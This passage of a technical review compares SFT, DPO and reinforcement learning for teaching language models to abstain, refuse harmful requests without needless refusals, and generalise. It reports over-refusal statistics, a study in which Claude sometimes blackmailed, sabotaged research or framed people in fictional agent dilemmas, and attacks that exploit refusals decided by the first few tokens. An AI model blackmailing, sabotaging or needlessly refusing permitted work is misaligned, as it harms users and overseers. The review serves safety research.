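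Without the SFT term in the DPO loss, the share of questions the model answered correctly or rightly declined fell from 77.9% to 66.1%. Some of the apparent errors may have been abstentions worded differently, because the scorer recognised only the fixed sentence as an abstention, and the model trained without the SFT term sometimes failed to reproduce it. With a lower threshold for counting a question as known, the SFT term slightly reduced the score.

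The training data also have to match the particular model's knowledge. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on labels made for a Baichuan model, it answered only 9% of TriviaQA questions correctly and needlessly declined 36%.

### Rewarding abstention with reinforcement learning

Labels made before training can become outdated as the model changes. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids such labels by using GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, which samples new answers throughout training. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

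If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Abstaining earns 0, so answering has the higher average reward only if p is above 50%. If abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, guessing would have the higher average reward whenever the model had any chance of being right.

The next table gives average results on four question-answering tests, which the models took without retrieved documents. R-Tuning is SFT with "I don't know" as the answer to every training question that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

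| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / declined | Right when it answered | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 / 53 / 15 | 38% | 23 / 61 / 16 | 27% |
| SFT on correct answers | 25 / 75 / 0 | 25% | 21 / 79 / 0 | 21% |
| R-Tuning | 20 / 34 / 47 | 37% | 10 / 11 / 79 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 37 / 63 / 0 | 37% | 29 / 71 / 1 | 29% |
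| TruthRL | 31 / 21 / 49 | 60% | 19 / 13 / 69 | 59% |

SFT on correct answers eliminated abstentions and lowered accuracy, as Gekhman and colleagues' results would predict. R-Tuning reduced Llama's wrong answers, but the share of its answers that were right didn't improve, so declining questions at random would have had the same effect. Per hundred questions, TruthRL reduced Llama's wrong answers by 33 and its right answers by one, and reduced Qwen's wrong answers by 49 and its right answers by four. When Llama was given retrieved documents, TruthRL increased its right answers from 38 to 44 per hundred and cut its wrong ones from 54 to 19.

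R-Tuning also generalised badly to mathematics. Before training, one model solved 83% of the school problems in GSM8K. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91% and solved 2%. With TruthRL instead, it declined 3% and solved 85%.

Raising the reward for abstaining raises the confidence a model needs before it should answer. If the reward for abstaining is a and the probability of a correct answer is p, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 is greater than a, or when p is greater than (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried several values of a on CRAG, a test of factual questions, using Llama with retrieved documents.

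| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but their main score, right answers minus wrong ones, also counts abstentions as 0. If each abstention counted as half a point, a reward of 0.5 would beat a reward of 0 by 51.6 to 49.2. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

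## Training for safety without needless refusals

Training that makes refusals more likely tends to lower the harmful-compliance rate and raise the false-refusal rate. A lower harmful-compliance rate therefore doesn't show that the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Caution and discrimination

Suppose a model gives every prompt a danger score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. The scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and d′ (d-prime) is the number of standard deviations between their means. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model fails to refuse.

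| | 5% false refusals | 10% false refusals | 20% false refusals | 40% false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 74% | 61% | 44% | 23% |
| d′ = 2 | 36% | 24% | 12% | 4% |
| d′ = 3 | 9% | 4% | 2% | 0.3% |

Lowering the threshold makes a model refuse more harmful and harmless prompts alike, which moves it to the right along its row. Only better discrimination between the two moves it down to another row. A model with d′ = 1 that refuses 40% of harmless prompts fails to refuse about as many harmful ones as a model with d′ = 2 that refuses 10%. A test with only harmful prompts would give both models about the same score, although the first refuses four times as many harmless prompts.

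The two refusal rates are enough to estimate d′:

$$d'=z(\text{share of harmful prompts refused})-z(\text{share of harmless prompts refused})$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Models don't base refusals on a single normally distributed score, so d′ is only a rough guide to whether training changed a model's caution or its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

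### SFT and DPO in Hausa

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO in Hausa. The team machine-translated prompts and answer pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English safety dataset. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, and another 7,000 were left uncorrected. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA and tested it on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, using Gemini as the judge. The quality score below, from 0 to 100, measures the quality of the language in answers to harmful prompts.

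| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Answers to harmful prompts judged safe | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 100% | 2.1 |
| SFT, corrected data | 40.5% | 100% | 23.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, corrected data | 11.0% | 100% | 2.3 |
| SFT, all data | 24.5% | 100% | 35.0 |
| SFT, then DPO, all data | 11.0% | 100% | 3.6 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model learns how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. They argue that DPO widens the gap between refusing and complying but does not reward fluent Hausa, so the quality of the refusals falls back.

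A simpler explanation is that DPO undid the SFT. With the corrected data, the DPO model's scores are all close to the untrained model's, and many of its answers are similar too. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the SFT model told the user not to and warned of legal consequences. Neither the DPO model nor the untrained model refused. The untrained model described the shop, and the DPO model similarly invented some history for it. On one harmless question, these two models both switched to Chinese partway through their answers.

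It is also hard to see how DPO could have taught the model when to refuse, because all the training prompts came from harm categories and so no pair ranked a helpful answer to a harmless request above a refusal. The published results can't show whether DPO reversed the changes made by SFT or whether there was a technical error, such as testing the DPO adapter without the SFT one.

The perfect scores in the safety column don't show that the models refused, either. The paper calls this measure a refusal rate, but the judge was instructed to count any harmless answer as safe, and incoherent text is usually harmless. Lemofouet and colleagues make this point about the untrained model, and it applies equally to the DPO models.

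Even the false-refusal rates are uncertain. The judge classed answers to harmless prompts as helpful, partial or refused, and the helpfulness score gives half credit for partial answers. If the untrained model refused only 9.6% of these prompts, it should score at least 45% for helpfulness. The paper reports 25.6%, so the two figures can't both follow from those definitions.

### SFT and DPO in Arabic

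A larger study, *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), found no such clear benefit from DPO. It tested five models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. It measured the refusal rate on each set, which should be low for the harmless prompts and high for the harmful ones.

SFT on refusals alone made the models refuse almost everything. After ten training steps, or 320 examples, the Arabic-centred model ALLaM refused 99.9% of harmless prompts, up from 19.3%. Mixing in ordinary helpful answers prevented this. For each model, the team chose the mixture that gave the fewest false refusals while keeping the refusal rate on harmful prompts at 90% or above.

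They then ran DPO on 20,000 pairs. Half ranked a refusal above a harmful answer, and half ranked a helpful answer to a harmless prompt above a refusal. Each cell below gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused, and, in brackets, the d′ calculated from those two shares.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% / 86.2% (2.0) | 16.5% / 92.3% (2.4) | 16.3% / 88.1% (2.2) |
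| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% / 79.6% (2.1) | 22.0% / 92.8% (2.2) | 31.3% / 96.2% (2.3) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% / 71.1% (1.9) | 22.6% / 92.8% (2.2) | 17.9% / 86.1% (2.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% (1.9) | 18.6% / 92.4% (2.3) | 13.7% / 89.5% (2.3) |

SFT improved discrimination in all five models, most of all in Fanar, whose d′ rose from 1.2 to 2.4. The team has no direct DPO measurement for Fanar on these pairs. In the other four, DPO mostly changed how cautious the models were. It made Llama refuse more prompts of both kinds and both Qwen models refuse fewer of both. It hardly changed discrimination in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, and slightly reduced it in ALLaM and Qwen2.5-3B.

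The comparison is somewhat biased towards SFT, because the team used the test prompts to choose the best of several SFT mixtures, but ran DPO fewer times and with only one value of β. DPO was also unstable. In an earlier version of the experiment, two DPO runs on Llama produced models that refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts, although the only recorded difference between the runs was the order of the examples in the data file.

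That earlier version also provides a test of whether training directly against needless refusals helps, because its harmless pairs ranked two helpful answers, while the later version's ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. When the files had the same order, false-refusal rates in the two versions differed by about three points or less, with one exception, and neither version was consistently lower. The exception was the Llama setting, where the rate fell from 74.8% to 31.4% in the later version, but one run of each version isn't enough to show that the new pairs caused the drop. The other differences may be small because the harmless prompts came from a general collection, and learning to answer ordinary questions may do little to prevent refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

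A model can fail to refuse a harmful prompt without complying with it. The team had people check 300 answers, including 44 that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. Of these 44, 25 were harmful, 9 leaked some harmful content, in some cases alongside a refusal, 6 were confused and 4 steered the user towards something safe. Across all 300 answers, the judge model classified 16.7% of answers to harmless prompts and 82.0% of answers to harmful ones as refusals, whereas people classified 23.3% and 76.7% as refusals. These errors are as large as most of the changes from DPO, though some of the error should cancel out when the same judge scores both stages.

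The gains from SFT also carried over poorly to Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.3% of harmful Arabizi prompts after SFT, up from 30.0%. The safety examples were all in Modern Standard Arabic.

### What could explain the different results

Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured responses to harmful prompts. The Hausa study counted a confused answer as a success, but the Arabic study would not count it as a refusal. Under the Arabic study's rule, the Hausa DPO models would probably have refused far fewer harmful prompts than the SFT models did, and DPO would again appear to reduce needless refusals at the expense of safety.

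The Hausa and Arabic models also had different problems for DPO to correct after SFT. The Hausa model had been trained only on harmful prompts and refused 40.5% of harmless ones, so almost any weakening of that training would have reduced false refusals. The Arabic SFT data already contained helpful answers, and the team had selected mixtures with few false refusals.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also compares DPO and SFT, this time applying each separately to the same starting models. It reports the following shares of safe *XSTest* prompts that were refused and unsafe ones that received a harmful answer. Lower is better for both.

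| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.8% / 64.5% | 18.8% / 50.5% | 2.8% / 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% / 61.5% | 28.4% / 30.5% | 34.8% / 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% / 66.0% | 7.6% / 40.0% | 4.8% / 26.5% |

For Mistral, DPO produced fewer false refusals and fewer harmful answers than SFT. For Llama, it avoided most of SFT's false refusals, with nearly the same rate of harmful answers. For Qwen, it produced almost no harmful answers but the most false refusals in the table. These differences may come from the training data rather than the loss, because SFT used only refusals from one dataset, while DPO used safe and harmful answers from another.

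Yu and colleagues also propose limiting training to a small group of neurons involved in refusal. With SFT on Llama, this cut false refusals from 18.8% to 1.6%, but the rate of harmful answers rose from 50.5% to 62.0%, close to the untrained model's rate. In this case, the lower false-refusal rate may largely reflect weaker safety training.

### SafeDPO

Ordinary preference data can reward harmful answers, because raters who judge helpfulness may prefer a detailed answer to a dangerous question. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, correct this with a label for each answer, h = 0 if it is safe and h = 1 if it is unsafe. Before training, they change the pairs as follows:

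| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | None |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap them, so that the safe answer is the chosen one |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard the pair |

The rule follows from a strict version of the RLHF objective, in which the model should maximise reward but never give an unsafe answer. Setting the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity turns the usual solution into

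$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a safe answer then beats an unsafe one with certainty, which justifies the swap. Unsafe answers have probability zero, so comparing two of them gives no information about the solution.

SafeDPO also adds an extra margin, κ, to the DPO loss:

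$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta m-\kappa\,(h_r-h_c)\bigr)$$

The extra margin applies only when the rejected answer is unsafe. With κ = βλ, the loss is the same as in F-DPO, the factuality method from the previous section, except that it uses safety labels instead of factuality labels. The recommended strengths also match, since κ = 10 with β = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 100.

Kim and colleagues prove that κ doesn't change the ideal solution. The result has limited practical value, because the ideal margin between a safe and an unsafe answer is infinite with or without κ, and real training stops long before reaching it. At κ = 50, the model became less helpful. Likewise, only the ideal solution gives unsafe answers zero probability. A finite set of pairs leaves out most of the answers a model could give, and DPO can move probability to those answers.

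The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with SFT on PKU-SafeRLHF, then on about 27,000 pairs from the same dataset. They compared it with several alternatives on *XSTest*, using GPT-5.1 as the judge. The alternatives included SafeRLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with separate models for reward and harm, and two earlier methods for the same trade-off, SACPO and its variant P-SACPO.

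| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 85.5% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen answer is unsafe | 0.4% | 73.5% |
| DPO on safety | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| SafeRLHF | 3.2% | 15.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 14.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 0% |

Discarding the bad pairs had little effect, so swapping the preferred and rejected answers matters. Swapped pairs train the model to avoid the unsafe answer, whereas discarding the pairs only stops rewarding it.

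SafeDPO gave no harmful answers but refused at least three times as many harmless prompts as any other method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict constraint, which makes the model conservative in borderline cases. The method also has no rule against needless refusals. A refusal always counts as safe, and training discourages it only if the data pair it with a safe answer that raters found more helpful.

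It is unclear whether SafeDPO is better than the other methods at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones or is just more cautious. It gave no harmful answers to 200 unsafe prompts, but its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, if every safe answer to an unsafe prompt counts as a refusal, SafeDPO's d′ would be 3.3, the same as P-SACPO's.

The paper's ablations understate the effect of the extra margin, κ. Adding a margin of κ = 10 to DPO on safety preferences raised the share of PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts answered safely from 76.8% to 93.9%, close to SafeDPO's 97.2%. SafeDPO was more helpful, though, scoring 4.9 against 3.4 on a scale where the SFT model scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness scores 10.

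Helpfulness is an ambiguous measure on harmful prompts. Human raters found 87% of the SFT model's answers helpful, compared with 50% of SafeDPO's, but they had instructions to ignore safety, so good advice on committing a crime counted as helpful. GPT-4 ranked SafeDPO highest for helpfulness, possibly because GPT-4 favoured safe answers. Neither result measures how often the model fails to help users with legitimate requests, so the *XSTest* figures matter more here.

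### Bi-factorial preference optimisation

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two kinds of label but ranks all four kinds of answer. A helpful, safe answer ranks first, followed by an unhelpful safe one, such as a bare refusal. A harmful answer with little useful detail ranks third, and a detailed harmful answer ranks last.

Their loss sets a target for each pair. Let m be the margin of the more helpful answer over the less helpful one, and let s be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Then

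$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BFPO}}=\left(m-\frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2,\qquad g=\tfrac{3}{2}\,s_{\text{more helpful}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{less helpful}}-\alpha$$

With the paper's settings of α = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the targets are:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | g | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | 50 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | −50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 | −100 |

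A negative target means the model should learn to prefer the less helpful answer. The four targets are consistent with one another because they equal the differences between fixed scores of 100, 50, 0 and −50 for the four kinds of answer, from best to worst. Unlike SafeDPO, the method learns from pairs of unsafe answers by favouring the less useful one. The squared loss also stops encouraging a larger margin once the margin reaches its target, whereas DPO always rewards a larger one.

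In principle, this ranking discourages needless refusals. A helpful answer to a harmless prompt should gain 50 relative to a refusal, if the data contain pairs that compare the two.

Zhang and colleagues ran SFT on Mistral 7B and then trained it on 30,000 general pairs from UltraFeedback and 30,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The safety column below gives the share of answers that were harmless when the prompt was designed to elicit harmful text. IPO is an earlier method that also uses a squared loss, but with the same target for every pair.

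| Training after SFT | AlpacaEval | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, general pairs only | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety pairs only | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| DPO, both | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| Bi-factorial, both | 13.3 | 95.2% |

Ordinary DPO on the mixed data made the model less safe than DPO on general pairs alone, so adding safety pairs is not enough. IPO recovered most of the lost safety without the four-way ranking. The ranking and the team's other changes, which included drawing equally from the two datasets in every batch, added about 5 points. When the team removed the equal sampling and set α to 0, harmless answers fell to 88.8% and AlpacaEval rose to 15.6, again trading safety for helpfulness.

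The method also made an already trained chat model safer. The researchers had Zephyr answer 9,000 harmful prompts twice each and kept about 1,500 that had produced harmful answers. Training on the answer pairs for those prompts raised the share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 88.8%, compared with 74.4% for DPO. The same classifier labelled the training answers and scored the test answers, so part of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

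Few of AlpacaEval's instructions resemble harmful requests, so a model could score well on it and still refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. The main experiments therefore show that the method preserves general helpfulness, but not how often the trained models refuse harmless requests.

### An earlier comparison in six languages

The same gap affects *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), an influential comparison that trained an 8-billion-parameter model in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic, with safety examples making up 15% of the data. SFT on the chosen answers reduced harmful outputs by 56.6%, and SFT followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7%. DPO therefore added nothing to safety, but it raised the win rate against the original model on general prompts from 67.4% to 71%.

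DPO without the extra SFT stage had a lower win rate (48%) than DPO with SFT first, and its harmful-output rate was about 10 points higher. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so an unfamiliar chat format does not fully explain the worse results.

Human raters found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did, but ranked the methods the same way. They judged 57% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 26% after SFT and 31% after SFT and DPO. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that safety need not reduce general performance. Their tests reasonably support this, but the general prompts were not chosen to look dangerous, so the models could still have refused more harmless requests that do look dangerous.

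### Scale's safety training for Nemotron

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (December 2026) reports both errors for a commercial project, the safety training of NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Scale's benchmark FORTRESS contains 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them, and lower scores are better on both halves.

With the model's reasoning switched on, SFT on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts lowered the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages, which included DPO on synthetic reasoning examples, lowered it to 15.3, but by then the over-refusal score had risen from 8.0% to 12.5%. The Arabic results for Llama were similar, in that SFT made the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and DPO mainly made it more cautious, but there SFT also added refusals. Because the later stages combined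 several changes, DPO may not have caused all of the increase in over-refusal here.

Scale AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also made both the SFT data and the benchmark. Even if the training set contained no test prompts, the company's idea of a borderline request may have shaped both, which would make the improvement larger than it would be on an outside test.

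A second experiment used reinforcement learning to stop another Nemotron model from profiling people, for example by flagging which job candidates were probably foreign-born. Each request in the test was paired with a lawful version that left out the profiling. After training, the model declined 59% of the profiling requests, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas that the training data did not cover. However, it refused slightly more harmless requests on a separate benchmark than it had before training.

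### Choosing the balance

When training reduces one error but increases the other, the better model depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage each error does. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, the Arabic figures imply that adding DPO to Qwen2.5-3B would prevent about 465 needless refusals but leave about 7 more harmful requests unrefused. DPO is then worth using only if one unrefused harmful request does less damage than about 70 needless refusals. For the same requests, adding DPO to Llama would stop 3 more harmful requests but cause about 920 more needless refusals, so it is worth using only if one unrefused harmful request does more damage than about 270 needless refusals.

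Each further gain in safety also tends to bring a larger increase in false refusals. When Zbib and colleagues raised their target from refusing 90% of harmful prompts to 95%, the lowest false-refusal rate among the tested versions that met the target rose from 22.0% to 31.2% for Llama and from 16.5% to 39.9% for ALLaM. No tested version of Fanar met the higher target.

A developer should therefore set a limit on one type of error before training, then choose the version within that limit that makes the fewest errors of the other type. The calculation has to use the expected mix of requests, because the test sets contain far more harmful prompts than most services receive. If half of all requests were harmful, the break-even figure for Qwen2.5-3B would fall from 70 needless refusals to 0.7.

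## Robustness to unfamiliar prompts, attacks and later training

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request that resembles its training data and still comply with many that don't. It may also fail under attack, or become less safe when a developer later trains it for something else. DPO does better in some tests of these problems and SFT in others, often because the two methods were used with different data.

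### Harmful requests from new sources

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on harmful prompts from familiar and unfamiliar sources. The team first ran SFT on LLaMA-7B with general instructions. They then trained four versions of that model, one each with DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO, on a mix of general preference data and about 10,800 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF.

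The table gives harmful-compliance rates on held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and on two sets not used in training, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. A judge model compared each answer with a safe reference answer, and people agreed with its safety verdicts 98% of the time.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails (new) | DataAdvisor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
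| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the SFT model had seen no safety data, while the other four had. The difference between 91.4% and 2.6% therefore measures the combined effect of safety data and DPO. To isolate the effect of DPO, the team would have had to run SFT on the safe answers from the same data.

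The comparison between DPO and ORPO is fairer, because both used the same preference data. They were 5.5 points apart on familiar prompts and 47.5 points apart on DataAdvisor. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the SFT term in ORPO's loss caused its poor generalisation. But KTO has no such term, and its rate also rose steeply on the new prompts. ORPO's learning rate was also eight times DPO's. Since ORPO's loss is mostly SFT, the result is weak evidence about adding a small SFT term to DPO.

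DPO's lead shrank on a second model, Qwen2, where DPO complied with about 42% of the prompts in each new set, compared with 48% and 60% for ORPO and 17% and 16% for KTO. The 0.4% rate reported for the Qwen2 SFT model on BeaverTails is probably a misprint, because the reported drop in safety between familiar and new prompts implies a rate of about 60%.

The LLaMA models in the table refused at most about 3% of harmless prompts, but these prompts were ordinary instructions rather than harmless requests that look dangerous.

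### Accuracy and length on new tasks

The same study found much smaller differences in factuality. The judge rated 63.4% of the DPO model's answers to AlpacaEval prompts at least as accurate and complete as the reference answers, compared with 62.0% of the SFT model's. On harder instructions with several steps, the figures were 82.7% and 75.8%. On summaries of Reddit posts, scores from a separate classifier were almost the same.

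Janiak and colleagues conclude that SFT generalises worst on factuality, but these figures, which come from sampling with little randomness, don't clearly show this. Between familiar prompts and AlpacaEval, factuality fell by 14.1 points for SFT and 14.6 for DPO. With more random sampling, DPO's advantage on AlpacaEval grew to 5.7 points.

DPO also made answers longer. On AlpacaEval, the judge rated 31.7% of the DPO model's answers at least as concise as the reference, compared with 53.4% for SFT and 58.4% for PPO. People agreed with the judge on conciseness only 63% of the time, so the exact gap is uncertain.

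The study extends work by Kirk and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that RLHF with PPO generalised better than SFT to unfamiliar prompts but produced less varied answers. On one of their measures, Janiak and colleagues also found less variety after most kinds of preference training, though their combined score differed little between methods.

### The dispute over memorisation

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim about SFT in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a Llama model on a card game, where the player combines four cards to make 24, and on a street-navigation task. They then changed the rules given in the prompt, so that picture cards that had all counted as 10 now counted as 11, 12 and 13, and compass directions became directions such as "left" and "right". The table shows results on the text versions of both tasks.

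| Test with changed rules | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation steps correct | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

This experiment used PPO for reinforcement learning, with a program that checked the answers. The result may not apply to DPO, which learns from a fixed set of recorded answers, as SFT does. Chu and colleagues also found that PPO needed an earlier SFT stage to teach the model the answer format.

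Later papers traced much of SFT's failure to the data and training schedule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After SFT with one fixed set of instructions, Llama-3.1-8B solved 92% of familiar Sokoban puzzles but none in which the commands had new names. When the researchers gave it the new names but scored its answers by the old ones, it succeeded 90% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed in training.

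Giving the commands random names during training raised success with new names to 85–91%, and adding worked reasoning raised it to 95–99%. A model trained with reinforcement learning reached only 10–28%, but it was a weak comparison because it solved just 43% of the familiar puzzles.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, whereas SFT at first used one correct solution. When SFT received as many attempts, including the wrong ones, it generalised about as well as reinforcement learning. It did better when 90% of the attempts came from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger one.

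Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that training time matters too. They trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. Its scores on several unrelated tasks fell at first and then recovered. After eight passes through the data, its score on a graduate-level science test had risen from 44% to 63%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same data. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality made even the larger model worse on most tests.

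These replies show that SFT can generalise well, but not that developers can skip reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning in the Sokoban experiment came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, and most of Hou and colleagues' best mixture came from such a model. In both cases, SFT may have passed on solutions that were found through reinforcement learning.

The disagreement continues. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists evidence on both sides, including a finding that even incorrect reasoning can improve results on unfamiliar tasks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT in models that handle images, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

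All these experiments concern puzzles, navigation and reasoning, so they can't show how SFT and DPO compare on safety. But they give developers a good reason to vary the instructions that accompany their safety examples.

### Demonstrations that give reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after SFT on different data.

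| SFT data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data looked least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to those in the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour.

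The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

This is strong evidence against the view that SFT can only teach a model to copy its examples. It doesn't show that SFT is better than preference optimisation, because the team didn't run DPO on the same material. The team reports that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also made the models, the data and the tests. The earlier versions of Claude in these experiments had already been through other safety training.

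More varied prompts also helped reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues added software tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to their safety training, without changing the users' requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the fictional dilemmas improved faster.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In many models, the first few words of an answer largely determine whether it will be a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues drew attention to this weakness in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024).

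Let p be the probability that an answer to a harmful request opens with a refusal, and q the probability that an answer that opens helpfully later turns into a refusal. The harmful-compliance rate is then (1 − p)(1 − q). With p = 0.95 and q = 0, the rate is 5%, and an attack that lowers p to 0.1 raises the rate to 90%. If q were 0.9, the same attack would raise the rate from 0.5% to 9%.

Ordinary safety data does little to raise q. It contains answers that refuse from the first word and, for DPO, answers that comply from the first word, but none that begin harmfully and then stop. Once a model has learned to open with "I can't", the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, so the model learns little more from SFT. DPO can also create a large margin from the first few tokens alone.

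To remedy this, Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed adding training examples that start with the opening of a harmful answer, which the model learns to follow with a refusal.

### A different loss for refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combine this remedy with a new loss. They criticise DPO for two effects described earlier: its push towards a refusal weakens as the margin grows, even if the refusal is still improbable, and answers outside the pair can gain probability that the refusal loses.

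Their method, DOOR, trains the refusal and the harmful answer separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x,\,y_{r,<k})+\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\bigl(-\beta\,\Delta(y_r)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here y_c is the refusal and y_{r,<k} is the opening of the harmful answer, cut off at a random length. The first term uses SFT to train the model to refuse after this opening. The second makes the whole harmful answer less probable. A further SFT term on ordinary instructions protects the model's general abilities.

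DOOR keeps the refusal term at full weight, but reduces the weight on lowering the harmful answer as that answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.5, as in the experiments, this second weight falls from 1 to 0.013 once the harmful answer's log-probability has dropped by 10. Under DPO, the push on the refusal shrinks by the same proportion if the refusal's log-probability has not changed.

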